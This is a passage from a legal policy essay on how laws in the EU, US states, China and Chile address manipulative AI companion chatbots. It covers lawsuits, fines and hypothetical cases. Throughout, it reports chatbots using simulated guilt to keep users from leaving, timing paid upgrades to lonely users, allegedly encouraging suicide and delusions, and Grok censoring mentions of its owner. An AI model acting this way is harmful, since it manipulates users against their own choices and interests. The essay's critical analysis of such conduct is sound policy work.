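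| State attorneys general against OpenAI | The company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not | None; the suits are pending |

The best-known wrongful-death suit is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury will, because the case settled in early 2026.

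Mills overstates the case in saying that the settlements, the FTC complaint and the Italian fine established "concrete legal liability". A settlement may show that a company considered a trial risky or expensive, but it sets no precedent, and a complaint to an agency is only a request to act. The Italian fine did involve a finding of liability, but under data protection law, so it does not establish that Replika manipulated anyone.

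The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida did in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

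The attorneys general focus on what OpenAI told the public about safety. Proving that a statement about a product was misleading can be easier than proving that a conversation overpowered someone's judgement. But a court could then penalise a company for the statement without deciding whether the design was manipulative, and a company that had promised less would be harder to penalise.

Europeans can also bring private challenges. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, has challenged Snap over My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, which many children use. SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend* argues that warning children to check the chatbot's answers and not to share sensitive information does not relieve Snap of responsibility.

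People who win a case against an AI company may recover little or nothing if it goes bankrupt, and their private conversations may pass to a new owner. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported. In December the company said that a buyer had offered more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. It said the sale would include users' data, except data from users under 18. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

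### Proof, speed and remedy

| Route | What must be proved | Speed so far | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A prohibited technique or exploitation, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | No known decision four months after enforcement began | Fines and corrective orders; compensation only under other laws |
| New York companion law | A missing notice or protocol | In force since November 2025 | Penalties that the attorney general seeks |
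| California's SB 243 | A breach of a listed duty and a resulting injury | In force since January 2026 | Court orders and damages |
| EU consumer law | A practice likely to change an average consumer's decision | Already in force; the Digital Fairness Act is a proposal | Mainly fines and orders to stop |
| Wrongful-death suit | Fault or a defective design that caused the death | About 15 months to settlement in Garcia | Compensation |
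| Attorney general's suit | Usually deceptive or unfair conduct | Pending since June and October 2026 | Penalties and court orders |
| Chile's AI bill | Harmful manipulation, in wording that may change | Not yet law | Fines |

Causation is hardest to prove in the wrongful-death suits. A family has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the person's life, usually using chat logs that the company holds. Under the AI Act, an authority can act when harm is only likely, but it must disregard outside causes that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. A claimant under SB 243 has the narrower task of connecting the injury to a specific breach, such as the lack of a crisis protocol.

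Italy's data protection authority intervened fastest. It ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, two years before the AI Act's bans applied, and fined the company in 2025. Such an order can protect every user in the country at once, but the regulator must find a fault in how the company handles personal data.

Most of these routes would do little for an adult who pays for a companion app for months because its chatbot pleads with them whenever they try to leave. In New York or California, the operator may have complied with every duty in the companion law. In the EU, the user could complain under the AI Act, but an authority would have to find that the dependence or the expense was a significant harm. Consumer law looks more promising, because the test would be whether the pleading was likely to affect an ordinary customer's decision to keep paying. In Chile,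 the user could file a *recurso de protección* based on psychic integrity, but the appeals court in Girardi's case required a current and concrete threat. The Supreme Court never said what counts as such a threat when a chatbot uses only words.

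## Testing which lessons carry over to AI

Chile's experience and the laws that followed it suggest seven lessons for anyone drafting rules on persuasive AI. The lessons rest on one constitutional clause, one Supreme Court judgment, one unfinished bill and a handful of American statutes that no authority is known to have enforced. Drafters can learn from these few cases how and why a law fails, but not how often such laws fail or whether a better text would have protected anyone.

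### Define conduct and effect, not an organ or a signal

The main support for this lesson is that laws on neural data and brain activity do not cover chat messages. This follows from the laws' wording, so no court case has to confirm it.

A replacement for the signal is harder to identify. A rule based only on effects on the mind would cover every conversation. The EU's manipulation ban is narrower, but the elements that narrow it, such as significant harm, are hard to prove.

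Laws that describe the prohibited conduct avoid much of this difficulty. Washington State's law on companion chatbots, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know the user is a minor or aim the chatbot at minors. The Washington State Legislature's bill text lists examples, including excessive praise meant to foster attachment and simulated guilt when a user wants to leave. Connecticut's companion law is stricter. Companies may not offer minors a chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). An inspector could check that before any child came to harm. But Connecticut's law also takes effect in 2027, so there is no evidence yet that rules of this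 kind work.

### Write duties that bind without a further statute

Chileans have waited five years for the statute that their constitutional clause requires, and Vermont's 2026 act on neurological rights also postponed the rules. The EU avoided this mistake in the AI Act, whose bans are directly applicable according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). But no authority is known to have applied the manipulation ban yet, so direct application is not enough by itself.

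AI models change within months, which gives legislators a reason to leave details for later. Colorado did so without postponing the duty itself. Its chatbot law requires providers to take "reasonable measures" against replies to minors that simulate emotional dependence. In August 2026 the attorney general proposed rules for judging those measures by whether a provider tested its safeguards, monitored them, fixed problems and kept records. Tobey and colleagues note that the law does not require such rules, so the duty would stand without them.

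Chile's delay is weak evidence that constitutional clauses usually stall, because the neurotechnology bill also lost its main sponsor and doctors objected to it. The delay is stronger evidence of what people lack while they wait for the bill to pass.

### Name a supervisor whose powers cover the product

In the Emotiv case, the Supreme Court sent the headset to a health agency that had no power over it. This is the best-documented failure in Chile, and one case is convincing because an agency can't use powers it doesn't have.

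A companion chatbot would cause a worse version of the same problem. A company can market it as entertainment while customers use it for emotional support, so health, consumer and data protection authorities could each assume that another authority is responsible for it. The Future of Privacy Forum already calls the EU's supervision of its AI bans "highly fragmented and decentralized".

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, put the national internet regulator in charge of coordination, with several other bodies sharing enforcement. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before they list it. However, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the rules probably do not extend to providers outside China. Chile would need to cover foreign providers,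 since many of the chatbots its residents use come from abroad.

### Cover inferences

Laws that protect only one source of data miss the same conclusion when software draws it from another. That much carries over to AI.

A general ban on inferring mental states does not carry over to AI. A chatbot has to judge a user's mood to answer sensibly, and some protective rules depend on it doing so. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the draft of China's rules directed providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence. The final version, translated into Japanese in the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires providers to respond to extreme emotions and to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. Providers can't do this without watching for signs of distress.

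For chatbots, it makes more sense to restrict how companies use an inference. China's rules require separate consent before a provider trains a model on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise. Legislators could also forbid companies from using signs of loneliness to time a sales offer. California's ban on inferring workers' emotions is better suited to the workplace, because employers rarely need to know them. None of these rules has a track record, so the case for covering inferences rests more on gaps in other laws than on proven success.

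### Exempt beneficial uses

For nine years, Chile's 2012 law on patients' rights blocked research on people who could not consent. The law is evidence that a rule meant to protect vulnerable people can deprive them of something useful, though it was not a neurorights law.

Exemptions are harder to write for AI because the same features can help or harm. For example, a chatbot's warmth and memory can support a patient between therapy sessions or keep a customer paying. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) finds that the benefits and harms of AI companions depend heavily on design choices.

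China exempts categories such as learning tools, work assistants and customer service if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Washington exempts general virtual assistants and narrowly tailored educational tools, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. These exemptions are easy to apply, but a tutoring app can use pleas to keep a pupil from leaving, just as a companion app can. Definitions may also be too broad. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company that uses a chatty assistant to build brand loyalty may be regulated as a companion provider.

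It would be safer to exempt particular acts than whole categories of product. Any chatbot should be able to ask a suicidal user to stay until help arrives, but no product needs to make a pupil feel guilty about going to bed.

### Give claimants access to evidence

Muse customers learned about the AI training only from journalists, and nobody is known to have checked that Emotiv deleted Girardi's data. These two cases are weak evidence for a general lesson. Stronger evidence comes from research on AI itself, such as the experiment in which most shoppers didn't notice that a chatbot was promoting sponsored books.

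Chatbot users can read and save what the chatbot told them, which gives them one advantage over headset users. But they can't see the company's instructions to the model, its internal tests or its reasons for a design, and a lawsuit may depend on documents that show these.

Under Washington's law, users can sue for actual damages, a court order and legal costs (Mayer Brown, 2026). Courts may triple the damages, but the law sets no minimum sum, so someone with a small loss has little to gain by suing (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). The California Legislature's *SB 1119* analysis describes a bill that combined lawsuits by harmed children with annual independent audits of chatbot operators. Audits would help most with practices that users can't detect.

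### Hear specialists before voting

The Chilean senators heard from few constitutional lawyers and no headset company before they approved the clause, and the result was vague. Better hearings might not have produced a better text, though. The committee that rewrote the neurotechnology bill had legal advisers over twelve sessions and still produced a criminal provision that might apply to a surgeon whose patient dies.

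This is the weakest of the seven lessons, since nobody can know what the senators would have written after different hearings. Still, consultation is much easier than repairing a bad law. For AI, legislators would need to hear from people who can test a system independently, because the companies they want to regulate hold much of the relevant knowledge.

### A chatbot that uses guilt and sells an upgrade

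Suppose a lonely man of 45 talks to a companion chatbot every evening. He knows it is an AI. When he types "goodnight", it replies that it exists only for him and will be hurt if he goes. He stays, and a few minutes later it offers him a paid version so that they "never have to be apart", which he buys. The company has not used a sensor or lied about the price.

The table assumes that each rule applies to him and to the company. The first rule was only a draft, so its entry is a guess at how a court would have read it.

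| Rule | Does it catch the conduct? | What must be proved | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's 2020 draft | Possibly | Technology disturbed his psychic integrity without due consent | The user, in court |
| Chile's 2021 clause | Doubtful; only through the general guarantee of psychic integrity | An actual or threatened violation of that integrity | The user, in court; Congress, by passing a statute |
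| Connecticut's neural data law | No | Nothing he could prove would help, because nobody measured his nervous system | The attorney general, if neural data were involved |
| EU manipulation ban | Perhaps | A manipulative technique, a distorted and impaired decision, and likely significant harm | The competent authority; the user can complain |
| China's duty on exit | Yes for the plea to stay; not for the sale itself | He asked to leave and the chatbot kept talking in a way that obstructed him | The internet regulator and other authorities |

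The 2020 draft would have given him the best argument under Chilean law. Its ban covered "any technological mechanism", and it opened by saying that integrity allows people to enjoy their identity and freedom fully. The company could respond that the preamble, which the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile reproduces, defined neurotechnology as a direct connection between devices and the nervous system. It could also say that one uncomfortable evening does not disturb anyone's integrity, and that he had accepted the app's terms. Under the 2021 clause, he could rely only on the older, more general guarantee of psychic integrity.

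Connecticut's neural data law has a useful rule that consent obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. A guilt-inducing plea might qualify as a dark pattern, but the rule concerns consent to data processing, so it does not help a man who agreed to a purchase.

The main obstacle to applying the EU ban is its requirement of significant harm, which a subscription fee and some lost sleep may not meet. The separate ban on exploitation does not cover loneliness. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* describes "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop through conversations with the chatbot, and argues that the AI Act is poorly suited to harm that builds up in a relationship over time. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer federation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards in this area "feeble".

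China's rule on leaving is much easier to apply. Article 19 requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from obstructing them by continuing the interaction. An inspector could test compliance by sending the app a hundred requests to leave and reading the replies.

Proving that guilt kept him there would be far harder. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed 42 seconds on average, more than twice as long as people who read a neutral goodbye, but the guilt they reported did not explain why they stayed. Of the participants whose replies the researchers examined, 54 percent answered politely and 21 percent objected. The participants had only just met the chatbot, so guilt may matter more after months of use. Either way, a law that requires proof that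 guilt kept the user there could fail where a rule on the chatbot's reply would succeed.

Article 19 still has gaps. The company could argue that "goodnight" is small talk and that the exit button worked throughout. Many users also leave without saying goodbye. In the three sets of conversations De Freitas and colleagues checked, only 12 to 23 percent contained a farewell, though the share rose as conversations grew longer. The sale would need a separate rule. Article 8 of the Chinese rules bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, but an authority would have to show that buying the upgrade was unreasonable and harmed his lawful interests. The fines are also small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars) for serious breaches that do not endanger life or health.

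Washington's ban on simulated guilt protects a 17-year-old user but not a 45-year-old, who gets only reminders that he is talking to a machine. A bill from the Illinois General Assembly would protect the 45-year-old too, by prohibiting unsolicited messages of simulated distress when someone tries to leave, unless an adult user has switched the feature on.

### A chatbot that changes a voter's mind

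Suppose a campaign offers a chatbot that openly argues for its candidate. A voter who can leave whenever she likes asks it about housing policy for half an hour, gets accurate answers with sources, and decides to support the other party.

A good law should not restrict this conversation, and most of the five rules don't. The neural data law does not apply. In the EU, the conversation looks like what Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) calls "lawful persuasion", influence that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. She has no obvious complaint under Chile's 2021 clause either.

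Under the 2020 draft, an opponent of the candidate could have argued that a technological mechanism had "disturbed" her mind without her due consent. A court would probably have rejected the claim, because she chose to have the conversation and learning something is not an injury. But the text of the ban did not distinguish persuasion from harm.

China's duty on exit does not apply, because nobody obstructed her. The same regulation could still prohibit the conversation if the chatbot counted as a companion. Article 8 bans manipulation, and it also bans content that goes against "socialist core values" or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. That ban could cover an accurate argument for political change.

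The example assumes that the chatbot is accurate, but the most persuasive models in experiments were often inaccurate. A legislator worried about inaccuracy could require campaigns to correct false claims and disclose who pays for the chatbot. A judge could enforce either rule without deciding whether the voter's mind had changed in the right way.

### Freedom of expression and vague rules

Laws on cognitive autonomy can conflict with freedom of expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, so restricting chatbots also affects people who want to read their answers. This is true even if a machine has no right to speak, and Garcia v. Character Technologies did not settle whether it does.

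The objection is strongest against rules based on effect, because any successful political argument has an effect. It is weaker against a duty to let people leave, since that duty suppresses no opinion and consumer law has long restricted what sellers may tell customers. A ban on simulated guilt falls in between, because an official has to read the message to decide whether it breaks the law. A rule against sending further messages until the user returns would avoid judging content, except to decide whether a message qualifies for an emergency exception.

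Vagueness makes the problem worse, because a company that can't tell what is lawful may block harmless conversations to be safe. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *Prohibited practices* that the EU bans require a case-by-case assessment, which is fair to unusual cases but gives developers little certainty. The Chinese rules have drawn similar criticism within China. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin find that the rules' definitions need improvement and recommend combining a general definition with a list of examples.

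Lists are clearer, but companies can design around them. The "one more thing" teaser that worked best in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues expresses no distress, loneliness or guilt, so the Illinois provision on simulated distress would not cover it. Washington's list only gives examples, and the law's general wording might cover the teaser if the teaser prolonged an emotional relationship with a minor. China's exit rule would probably cover it too.

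### Paternalism and state power

Some adults may enjoy a clingy chatbot, as others enjoy sad films, and may resent a government that decides this is bad for them. The Illinois bill would sensibly turn the feature off by default and let adults turn it on. A company could still pester people to change the setting, so the law would need to protect that choice too.

A duty to let users leave without manipulation is also less paternalistic than it looks, because it enforces the user's own decision to leave. In the sample De Freitas and colleagues examined, most people who kept talking after a chatbot replied manipulatively to their goodbye still wanted to leave. A limit on how many hours an adult may spend with a chatbot, by contrast, would override what the person wants.

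Protecting only children avoids the argument about adults but leaves the vulnerable ones unprotected. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* points out that the vulnerabilities chatbots can exploit do not disappear when someone comes of age. Dong and Wang would add a person's mental condition to the factors that identify vulnerable users in China. This might help the lonely man, but the company would have to learn more about his mind to know he qualified.

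The most serious objection is that a state with the power to forbid manipulation can decide which influences are acceptable. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), by Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, compares China's draft rules with the New York and California laws. Xin writes that the American states mostly leave users to decide for themselves and step in for extreme risks such as suicide, while China builds social values into the design of AI. She sees the Chinese approach as fuller protection for vulnerable people. China's ban on content that offends socialist values shows how the same approach can serve censorship.

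If legislators do nothing, someone still controls what people read. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, recalls that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and President Trump. Legislators can reduce the danger from the state by defining the prohibited conduct narrowly, excluding political opinions and letting courts review the regulator. They can also bind the government itself, as Chile's 2020 draft did by forbidding any "authority or individual" to disturb a person's integrity. The chatbot duties in Washington and China, by contrast, fall on providers.

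### Whether neurorights should extend to AI

Some authors want to extend the vocabulary of neurorights to platforms and chatbots. In his newspaper column *Neuroprotección*, the Chilean child psychiatrist Elías Arab (2026) takes up "neuroprotection", a term from the 2020 motion, and defines it as protecting the biological, psychological and social conditions in which a young person develops judgement and freedom. He wants a compulsory impact assessment for all digital technology the state provides to children and adolescents.

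Arab supports this with an OECD finding that Chilean adolescents spend more than 45 hours a week on social media, and with national studies in which over 60 percent of children and young people had symptoms of anxiety and depression. Those figures do not show that social media use caused the symptoms. His proposal is still practical, because the state can refuse to buy a product that fails the assessment. It would cover a chatbot in a public school but not one that a teenager downloads at home.

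The Tech Policy Press essay makes the broader claim that cognitive liberty is a question of corporate power, and it blames market concentration for what it calls "cognitive capture". It also says there are currently no clear restrictions on how companies may interfere with people's mental autonomy. That is too strong, since the EU ban and China's rules both restrict such interference, though weak enforcement makes the complaint understandable. MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target* discusses addictive chatbots and social networks in terms of fundamental rights, which apply whether or not a device touches the brain.

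Others keep neurorights tied to neurotechnology, as Ienca and Andorno did when they defined mental integrity and as the Neurorights Foundation does in its advice to American states. Bublitz would leave algorithmic bias to a wider law on AI. The Centre for Future Generations is concerned with what chatbots do to people's thinking, but it uses the term "cognitive integrity" because it finds that existing terms, including neurorights and cognitive liberty, do not adequately describe what is at stake.

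The case for extending neurorights to AI is strongest in principle. People who value control over their own minds have no reason to care whether they lost it to a headset or a conversation. But the safeguards differ, since an implant needs safety testing and a surgeon who explains the risks, while a companion chatbot needs to stop when its user says goodnight. A constitution could protect users of both under psychic integrity, as Chile's arguably did before 2021, and leave the specific duties to separate laws.
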